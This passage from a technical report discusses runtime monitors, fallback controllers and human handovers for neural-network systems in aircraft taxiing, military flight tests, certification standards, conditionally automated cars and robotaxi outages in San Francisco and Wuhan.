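where availability is the share of runs that the network completes without handing over. Take 1,000 runs and the 14% failure rate of the best retrained TaxiNet. Suppose engineers can set the monitor's threshold at three levels:

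| Setting | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Needless handovers | Failures | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 0 | 140 | 100% |
| Relaxed | 5% | 40% | 43 | 56 | 87.3% |
| Medium | 10% | 25% | 86 | 35 | 80.9% |
| Strict | 30% | 5% | 258 | 7 | 60.9% |

Moving from relaxed to medium adds about two needless handovers for each failure avoided, and moving from medium to strict adds about six. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the fallback. Stopping an aircraft on an empty taxiway delays it by a minute, but a person who has to take over 391 times in 1,000 runs gains little from the automation.

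The less often the network fails, the less likely an alarm is to be true. If the network fails in one run in 1,000, the medium setting produces 75 true alarms and 9,990 false ones in 100,000 runs, so more than 99% of the alarms are false. Torfah and colleagues warn that people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms.

*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off in CARLA, a driving simulator. The monitor chooses among 15 camera-based driving networks according to the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the distance to other road users. If it rates none of them as trustworthy, it switches to a slow fail-safe controller. A run succeeds if the car never leaves its lane for more than 30 time steps and, in the harder of two tasks, never crashes.

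In one set of tests, each network had learned to drive in only some conditions, but together the networks covered all the conditions tested. Success rose as the tolerated false-alarm rate increased from 5 to 30%, but peaked at 80% for plain steering and 70% in traffic with pedestrians. Even with a tolerated false-alarm rate of 30%, the monitor therefore missed many failures.

The results were worse when some conditions suited none of the networks. All the methods tested, including averaging the networks' outputs, then broke the rule in more than half of the runs. Tolerating more false alarms still improved success by up to 30% in steering and 20% in traffic.

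The method's theorem bounds the regret, which is the largest gap, over all conditions, between the failure probability of the monitor's choice and that of the best available choice. It does not bound the failure rate itself. If the best choice fails 40% of the time in fog, a monitor with zero regret also fails 40% of the time. After $T$ rounds of training, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, so training for 100,000 rounds instead of the 1,000 used here would make it only about six times smaller. The theorem also assumes that the probability of failure is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the measured conditions.

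Engineers can instead set a limit on the false-alarm rate in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues, whose method draws an ODD around recorded states, score every state by how well it fits the records. They set the cut-off using held-back good states. With 999 of these and a limit of 5%, the cut-off is the 50th-lowest score, and a new state from the same source falls below it at most 5% of the time. This limit does not cover misses, for which the method guarantees only that known bad states stay outside the boundary. The researchers chose not to use a neural network to detect unfamiliar states, because the network would need its own safety argument and ODD.

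### From simulated pictures to a real camera

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tried an ODD monitor on a real drone. A network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people on a landing site, using mannequins in place of real people. The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The team based these limits on the training data and engineering judgement, and did not search for failures to set them.

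Twelve flights produced 6,993 pictures, and the team labelled 587 of them by hand. Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. Within the ODD, these figures rose to 96% and 87%. The size of the improvement partly reflects the test plan, because the team deliberately broke one of the limits in six of the twelve flights. A monitor that checks only height, speed and angle would have raised no alarm for the 13% of mannequins that the network missed within the ODD.

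Torens and colleagues also measured properties of the camera images. For one flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and contrast barely changed, but the share of edge pixels never exceeded 0.01, while on the other flights it was at least 0.1. A threshold between those values would catch this fault. The monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested only whether it could recognise bad conditions, not whether a handover would have worked.

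A network can classify an unusual picture correctly and get a normal-looking one wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* warns that a monitor can be very good at spotting unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety. It recommends judging monitors by how many of the network's wrong answers they discard. By that standard, the 13% of mannequins that the drone's network missed inside its ODD matter more than the monitor's success with the tape.

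### Proofs about generated pictures

Katz, Corso and colleagues found a way to bring proof back. They trained a second network, a generator $G$, to draw the runway picture for any given position and heading $s$. The generator also takes two extra numbers $z$, which account for other differences between pictures, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Connecting the generator to the steering network $N$ gives a single network,

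$$N(G(s, z)),$$

with four inputs instead of 128. Ordinary verification methods can handle that.

The team divided the aircraft's positions and headings into cells and followed the aircraft from cell to cell, much as Katz, Julian and colleagues had done to calculate risk. They proved that, for every picture the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to its centre within a few seconds.

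Any cells where such a proof fails form an uncertified region of positions and headings, and a monitor could hand over control there. The monitor would need to get the aircraft's position from a source other than the camera, such as satellite navigation.

The value of the proof then depends on the generator. A generator that produces too little variety makes the proof easier but less meaningful, and one of the team's candidates had begun to produce repetitive pictures. The team therefore measured how far each real picture was from the nearest picture the generator could produce. But the pictures treated as real came from a simulator and covered only one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof doesn't cover an intersection like the one where TaxiNet failed.

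The method also scaled poorly. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced this to two sources of error. To calculate the next position, the original method pairs every state in a cell with every steering command possible anywhere in that cell. An aircraft at the left edge of a cell might always steer right, but the calculation also includes steering left. The method then rounds the result outwards to whole cells, and the overestimate grows with each step.

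Cai and colleagues kept each state together with its own command and analysed several steps at once. On the taxiing task, the original method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. On an emergency-braking task with 24 times as many pixel values, only the new method could prove any state safe. They state that safety on generated pictures doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

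One response is to monitor the proof's assumptions during operation. The taxiing proof assumes that the camera's pictures resemble the generator's, that the aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and that it turns as the model predicts. If any of these stops being true, the proof no longer applies and the fallback should take over, even though the aircraft may not be in danger.

Suppose three monitors estimate the probabilities that their assumptions hold at 99%, 98% and 97%. The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most 1% + 2% + 3%, so the proof applies with a probability of at least 94%, whether or not the assumptions tend to fail together. This bound holds only if the monitors' probabilities are accurate. Speed is easy to check, but it is much harder to judge whether a picture resembles the generator's output, and a monitor that learns to do so from simulated pictures may fail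 on the same real pictures as the steering network.

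## Flight tests and aviation rules: automatic fallbacks

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014, has the longest service record of any automatic fallback, but it takes over from human pilots. Learned systems have flown with comparable fallbacks only in tests. In all the cases below, engineers used predicted motion and operating limits, rather than failed proofs, to set the boundary at which the fallback takes over.

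### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Auto GCAS monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and then pulls up, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. According to the military aviation site Fighter Sweep, the aircraft pulls up at 5 g, or five times normal gravity.

Auto GCAS can act very late. Fighter Sweep describes a case in which an F-16 with a student pilot dived from 17,000 feet, and the system began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. In a vertical dive at that speed, the aircraft would have reached sea level in eight seconds. Pilots who black out under high g-forces often stay unconscious for longer than that. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports the rescue of one such pilot as the system's fourth confirmed save.

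The height at which a recovery has to start depends strongly on speed. For a rough estimate, treat the pull-out as part of a circle. An aircraft that dives at speed $V$ and angle $\gamma$ and pulls $n$ times normal gravity $g$ loses a height of about

$$h \approx \frac{V^2\,(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)\,g}$$

before it flies level. For a 45-degree dive and a 5 g pull, this gives 1,040 feet at 400 knots and 2,750 feet at 652 knots. Each second spent rolling upright costs another 780 feet at the higher speed. A warning at one fixed height would therefore come needlessly early for a slow aircraft or too late for a fast one.

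Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six manual warning systems. An engineer on the project told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, and other pilots ignored them or switched them off because they sounded too soon. The team concluded that a new system had to take control of the aircraft and be "nuisance free".

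That requirement conflicts with safety, since a larger height buffer prevents more crashes but interrupts more deliberate low flying. Engineers carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during test flights in 2010. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, they then adjusted the path predictions, the recoveries and the height buffers to widen protection and reduce nuisance activations.

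The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by the time a national commission on military aviation safety had published its final report. DefenceTalk reported a forecast, made before the system was introduced, that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. The number of lives saved has already passed that forecast. The system had the potential to save many lives because flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

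To calculate a success rate, engineers would need to know the number of saves and also the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground without a timely recovery. These accounts document no such crashes, but they are mostly reports of successes, so the absence is weak evidence that such crashes are rare.

### Testing a backup manoeuvre on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues used it to test Guardrails, a system that can supervise either a person or a learned pilot. A human pilot flew these tests and tried to break the limits.

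Guardrails sets its boundary by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. Let $\varphi(\theta, x)$ be the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of this turn, starting from state $x$. A function $h$ is positive while the aircraft obeys its limits, and $h_b$ is positive once the turn is complete and the aircraft can stay safe. The safety score is

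$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\, h_b(\varphi(T,x)),\; \min_{0\le\theta\le T} h(\varphi(\theta,x)) \right\},$$

where $T$ is how far ahead the simulation runs. If the score is at least zero, the backup can still save the aircraft. This is a recoverable region of the kind that the Simplex architecture needs, but the onboard computer works it out during the flight instead of storing it in advance.

The turn's radius is $V^2/(g\tan\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the bank angle, or about 2.5 kilometres for an aircraft at 400 knots with a 60-degree bank. An aircraft heading directly toward the edge of its permitted airspace must start turning at least that far away.

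Guardrails doesn't switch abruptly from pilot to backup. It mixes their commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the backup has a 5% share of control at a score of 3, a 37% share at a score of 1, and full control at zero. In the mathematical model, this keeps the aircraft inside the recoverable region.

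Over five flights and 14 tests, the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and its permitted airspace, even when the pilot rolled towards the edge. Singletary and colleagues count every test as a success, although the aircraft briefly exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited the commanded g-force, but the real aircraft overshot the command, which never happens in Guardrails' simplified model. A slightly lower limit on the command would allow for the overshoot.

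The flights also showed a drawback of blending. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the backup's share of control rose and fell. Giving the backup more control would dampen the motion but leave the pilot with less. Guardrails also intervened quite far above the floor, which restricted some safe flying. Fourteen planned tests can reveal such problems, but they are far too few to show that serious failures are rare.

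### Learned pilots and their limits

Neural networks had flown the X-62A before the Guardrails tests. In 2023, AI pilots trained in simulation flew it in practice dogfights against human-piloted F-16s, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the team added structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team also encoded safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes changed the flight software within a day.

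The final fallback was the safety pilots on board, who could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights, as Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from collision, too little time for a pilot to notice and correct a mistake. Safety must therefore have depended heavily on the AI, the software limits and the planning of each encounter.

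The public accounts don't give enough detail to separate these contributions. Neither Kohler nor Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the values of the limits or the share of actions that the software changed, and the results of the dogfights are classified. A flight could finish without the safety pilot taking over whether the software never needed to correct the network or corrected it every few seconds.

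Testing has since expanded. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising. In August, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that AI agents had completed 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight X-62A flights. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes the aircraft as following AI commands within limits set by the user. These flights show that learned pilots can carry out more kinds of task, but an override rate, like those from the robot experiments, would be more informative about the limits.

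### TaxiNet with run-time monitors

Boeing's TaxiNet, the network that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera, gives a clearer view of how a fallback works. Engineers at Collins Aerospace surrounded it with monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in other ways. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three of them:

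- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocity over time and is the preferred source.
- A conventional vision program looks for the painted centreline. It takes over if GPS fails or becomes less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when neither of the others is available.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A second component then predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The boundary therefore depends on the runway, the braking distance and the uncertainty of the position estimate. Engineers could generate both components, but not the network, from formal specifications with proofs of correctness.

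The slow command prevents unnecessary stops. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and points 10 degrees away from the centreline. It needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 4.3 metres sideways in that distance. At half the speed, it needs 6.25 metres and drifts 1.1 metres. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate.

A fallback gets little testing if the network rarely makes mistakes, so the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the published examples, the monitors intervened before the aircraft broke its safety limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) similarly calls for some flights in a planned formation-flying test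 to replace the network with a scripted controller, specifically to test the collision and airspace protections.

Boeing also tried safety methods from several teams on a small aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the aircraft steered around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured its camera. DARPA does not report the number of runs, missed faults or needless stops, so this demonstration does not show how reliable the methods are. Boeing was still working on automatic taxiing in 2025, and under its design pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft (Boeing, 2025).

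### A failed proof and a monitor on the same project

An aircraft on a taxiway can stop, but one in flight needs another safe plan. Boeing used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train a collision-avoidance network. It demonstrated the network live at an airport in Washington State in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) reports a "relatively high number of failures" and concludes that the network needs a monitor.

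Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes such a monitor on a Boeing test aircraft:

1. The network and a conventional backup planner each propose a way around the other aircraft.
2. The monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft under each plan.
3. It checks whether they would stay far enough apart.
4. It selects one of the plans and passes it to the autopilot.

The demonstrations included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

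The same team also analysed the network with the verifier Marabou. As expected, when the aircraft were flying in the same direction, the network always turned away from an intruder closer than 2,750 metres. But Marabou found a case in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

This project had both a failed proof and a working fallback, but it did not use the proof to decide where the network could act on its own. The monitor chose between plans by predicting their paths, whether or not the verifier had certified the network in that situation. Engineers could have combined the two by sending every uncertified situation to the backup planner, but this would have saved little computing unless they also trusted the proofs enough to skip the path check everywhere else.

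### What aviation standards allow

Collins Aerospace points out that civil certification normally requires engineers to specify a system's correct behaviour completely and verify it before operation. Engineers also have to show that the software does nothing unintended. For ordinary software, they can do this by tracing each line of code to a requirement. Tracing doesn't work for neural networks because their weights don't correspond to individual requirements.

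One response is to require proof for the monitor and fallback rather than for the learned system. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for drones, describes how to do this for "complex functions", including neural networks. Cofer explains that the standard's developers want the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept monitors built this way, so that manufacturers could later change the network without recertifying the whole aircraft. Logan (2025) writes that Shield AI is already building a monitoring system for its AI pilot to the 2021 version of the standard.

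A boundary drawn from failed proofs would fit this architecture. In 2020, Cofer listed monitors that check a network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the state of the whole aircraft. Some input monitors detect regions where the network is known to perform poorly. Cofer also asked whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network itself, which is the main difficulty.

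The other approach is to gather enough evidence about the network. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, sets out objectives for this in a concept paper. Issue 02 of the paper, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA has since released Proposed Issue 03, which extends the scope to AI in general and renumbers the objectives. The proposal was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote about it in August 2026.

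A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing a more detailed process, known as ARP6983 or AS6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In Cofer's 2023 outline of the process, developers first define the operating conditions and collect data that represent them. They then check how the trained network handles new inputs, small disturbances and conditions near the edge of its domain. Finally, they show that the version on the aircraft's computer keeps the same properties. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

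How much evidence developers need depends on what a failure could cause. Aviation software has design assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have shown some learned systems, including one that classifies runway signs, to be compatible with existing processes up to level C. Cofer expects early approvals either for functions whose failure matters little or for small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. These small networks could reach level A, but camera networks could not yet.

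### The certification argument for a safety net

The safety net for aircraft collision avoidance belongs to the second group. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues state that a network replacing such a table can't be certified unless engineers can exhaustively verify that it is safe. With a safety net, engineers instead have to verify that the complete system corrects any mistakes the network makes.

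Christensen and colleagues treat the lookup table as the specification. Because their safety net stores a correction for every mismatch, the complete system agrees with its specification at every grid point. They match this argument to EASA's objectives. The most relevant ones are:

| Objective in Issue 02 | What developers must show | Evidence from the safety net | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
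| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs | Every valid grid point has been checked, so none is new | S-LM-06 and SU-LM-14 |
| LM-10 | The trained model meets its requirements | Each grid point is a test against the table | SU-LM-11 |
| LM-13 | The model is robust in adverse conditions | The check includes all edge cases on the grid, and a range check detects inputs outside it | SU-LM-13 |
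| IMP-11 | The model still meets its requirements once implemented | The same check, applied to the implemented system | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 |

LM-04 is usually the hardest of these. Suppose engineers tested the vertical system, VCAS, on a million random grid points and found no errors. At 99.9% confidence, the error rate could still be as high as 7 in a million, or about 250 wrong answers among its 36.5 million grid points. A complete check gives the network's exact error rate, 2.23% for VCAS, and the stored corrections then reduce the system's error rate on the grid to zero.

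LM-10 follows from the same check, because the only functional requirement is agreement with the table, however many corrections that takes.

IMP-11 needs more care, because a flight computer may round numbers differently from the workstation where engineers ran the check. The evidence is complete only if engineers repeat the check with the final code on the final hardware. This should be practical, since checking every VCAS grid point takes about 28 minutes at the processor speeds that Christensen and colleagues measured, and would take about two days on a computer 100 times slower.

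Proposed Issue 03 could create a new difficulty by splitting LM-04 into a limit that developers calculate in advance (S-LM-06) and one that they verify afterwards (SU-LM-14). Christensen and colleagues argue that the safety net meets SU-LM-14 by construction, but concede that theoretical limits are still too loose to meet S-LM-06 for large networks. It isn't clear whether EASA would accept a complete check in place of the advance calculation.

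The match with EASA's objectives is also the researchers' own assessment, not the agency's. It covers only the grid points and assumes the table is correct, so certifying the whole system would require separate evidence that rounding is safe and that the table's advice is good.

### When there is no complete specification

Most learned systems, including Boeing's collision-avoidance network, have no table of correct answers to copy. Engineers can run the network on a grid of situations to see what it does, but they would not learn whether each manoeuvre is right. They could store a list of situations in which it breaks a known rule, but they would have no correct manoeuvre to store with each one.

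LM-10 is then achievable only for the requirements that engineers can write down. Suppose two aircraft must stay 500 metres apart. A verifier could certify the network in some situations, and a proven backup planner could handle the rest. The system would meet that requirement within the assumptions of the proofs. But it might make sharp turns when no other aircraft is near, which the requirement doesn't forbid. A complete table excludes such behaviour because it specifies the right advisory for every situation.

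LM-04 no longer has a simple answer. To measure how often the network is wrong, engineers need situations with known right answers, and they usually have only a sample. They must again rely on statistical limits, which EASA acknowledges in its guidance are often too loose for large networks. For camera images, there are too many possible inputs even to list.

A narrower argument still holds, that the monitor and fallback keep the aircraft within stated limits whatever the network does. ASTM F3269 and the TaxiNet trials are based on this reasoning. It can support a claim that the aircraft will stay on the runway, but not that the network steers well. It also requires a fallback that engineers can verify independently, such as stopping on a taxiway. Engineers could use failed proofs to help decide when that fallback should act, but they would still need the missing specification.

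No publicly known certified aircraft system has a boundary that comes from failed proofs about a neural network. Auto GCAS is in service, but its boundary comes from predicted flight paths. ACAS Xa, the approved collision-avoidance system for airliners, uses tables instead of a neural network. The safety nets are still research demonstrations on simplified versions of the real task.

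## Service records and trials: handing over to a person

The cars and robotaxis below hand over to a person based on operating conditions and the driving software's uncertainty at the time, and the medical systems do so based on a score and a threshold that developers tune. None uses failed proofs for this. These cases test the handover, not how engineers set the limits on where a system may act on its own. Limits based on failed proofs would depend on the same handover if the fallback were a person.

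### How long drivers take

In a car with conditional automation, or Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but has to take over when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, and at Level 4 the car needs no driver within its ODD. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

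*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no reason to hurry.

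Comparisons within the same study show what slows drivers down or speeds them up:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something other than the road, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |

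Each row with an asterisk is based on five or fewer studies. The effect of traffic is particularly uncertain because a later meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times.

These are all averages, and a slow driver is more likely to crash than an average one. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some participants could have taken much longer than the means suggest. One experiment gives an idea of how much longer. Older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% of them would need more than 7 seconds. Covering 99% of them would take 10.3 seconds, more than twice the average. (The situation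 wasn't urgent, so some of them may have taken their time.)

Many experiments give drivers exactly 7 seconds to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and concludes that no fixed allowance suits all drivers and situations. The studies it compares recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, so the 10 seconds assumed in the earlier braking example is a reasonable middle value. On average, drivers make their first input after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended allowance leaves them another 6 seconds. They need that extra time because they may touch the brake before they understand the traffic around them.

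Drivers given far more time to take over may mistake the early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose adjusting the lead time to suit the driver and the situation, but the car would then have to predict the driver's takeover time before making the request.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies used real cars. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded, the average time was just 1.14 seconds, but those drivers may already have been watching the road. The figure is weak evidence of how quickly someone would take over after watching a film for 20 minutes.

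### A conditionally automated car that few people used

Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system called Drive Pilot. German regulators approved it at the end of 2021, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023. While it was driving, the person behind the wheel could watch videos or play games, and Mercedes accepted liability for accidents.

Drive Pilot's operational design domain (ODD) was very narrow. The system worked only at speeds up to 64 kilometres per hour, in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, and on roads mapped in detail. The low speed limit made a human fallback more practical, since a car covers 178 metres in 10 seconds at 64 kilometres per hour, compared with 361 metres at 130. But the limit also meant that the system was useful mainly in traffic jams.

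The S-Class that Mercedes launched in January 2026 no longer offers Drive Pilot, the company's Level 3 system, because customers rarely used it, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Drive Pilot had cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States. In November 2026 the company's chief technology officer said that Mercedes would skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4, which he doesn't expect in production cars until after 2030. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* reports that Level 3 proved too limited for real conditions.

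The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, covers city streets as well as motorways, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that it will reach Germany at the end of 2026.

The reports give low demand as the reason for the withdrawal, not crashes or failed takeovers, so they don't show whether Drive Pilot's handovers were safe. They do suggest that a system with a cautious boundary can cover too little of customers' driving for them to pay for it. A boundary based on failed proofs could have the same problem.

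### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis carry no driver. When the software is uncertain, it can send a request to a remote assistance agent, who gives advice but doesn't steer the car. Waymo's *Advice not control* reports about 70 agents on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections.

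Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator a timeline, and the city's agencies added theirs in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they show how the problem grew:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Signals begin to fail, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
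| About 17:00 | Requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold 10 minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problem cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. That leaves at most 64 stops where the car did not, which fits the report by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, of at least 63 manual retrievals, made after a public hearing.

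Neither Waymo's nor the city's figures measure the failed handovers exactly. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city identified 42 incidents, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, but considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo didn't disclose how long the stops lasted, so one that ended with the car driving on could have lasted two minutes or forty.

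The emergency hotline was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, once for 53 minutes, and spent over two and a half hours on the line in total, mostly on hold.

A shortage of agents may not have been the only cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have had trouble reaching an agent. Waymo blames the number of requests. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers each request separately may tell a car to go when the car in front can't move.

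Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that the cars there send requests less often. Both changes are meant to prevent a queue of requests, which is much more effective than hiring enough people to work through one.

### Why average staffing fails

A small queueing model shows why. Suppose there are $c$ agents, requests arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute, and each answer takes $s$ minutes. The load $a = \lambda s$ is the average number of agents who are busy. If $a$ is less than $c$, and cars make their requests independently of each other, the chance that a request has to wait is

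$$P(\text{wait}) = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}.$$

This is the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. It assumes that answer times vary randomly around their average.

Waymo has 3,000 cars and 70 agents. Suppose, to use two invented numbers, that each car asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes one minute. Then 25 requests arrive per minute, and 25 agents are busy on average. With 70 agents, almost no requests would have to wait. Even with 40, only about 0.4% would. A manager might conclude from this that the company has too many agents.

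Now let the power fail around 829 of the cars:

| What the 829 cars do | Requests per minute, whole fleet | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask as usual | 25 | Practically none |
| All ask once, in the same minute | 829 or more, for one minute | 5.4 minutes on average, 11 for the last car |
| Ask at every dark signal, 5 minutes' drive apart | 156 if nobody had to wait | About 10 minutes each time |
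| Ask at every fifth dark signal | 50 | Practically none |

In the second row, the requests add only 2.3% to the day's total of 36,000, so the daily average barely changes. The delay comes entirely from the requests arriving together. In the third row, each car drives for 5 minutes, waits for 10, and repeats this until the power returns. Cars in the rest of the city also wait, because they share the same agents.

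Waymo could remove the queue in the third row by more than doubling the number of agents, but they would have little to do on most days. It could instead let the cars cross four out of five dark signals without asking, which is roughly what marking a blackout area does. This is safe only if the cars can handle those signals alone.

The same problem would arise if the boundary came from a verifier. Suppose that a fleet of 3,000 cars spends 1% of its time in the uncertified region, so coverage by use is 99% however that time is distributed. If the cars enter the region independently, about 30 need a person at any moment. If the 1% consists of heavy storms that hit the whole fleet, all 3,000 need a person at once during a storm and none do the rest of the time.

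### Wuhan and the November flood

A larger failure followed in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, lost the connection between its cars and its cloud platform. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that this triggered the cars' emergency fallback, which was to stop where they were. About 80 to 100 cars stopped on main roads, including elevated ones, and several drivers hit them from behind. The AI Incident Database records that police reported no injuries.

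One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The car's emergency button didn't help, and traffic police eventually got the passenger out. Another passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Baidu's robotaxi service stayed off Wuhan's roads for about four months and then resumed in three districts. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months.

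San Francisco had too few remote agents to handle the requests. In Wuhan the cars couldn't reach anyone, so more agents would have made no difference. A draft Chinese national standard from June 2026 would require the onboard system to handle the situation sensibly by itself if communication is unreliable or remote help fails. Under that rule, a remote person can improve the outcome, but the car needs a second fallback that works without one.

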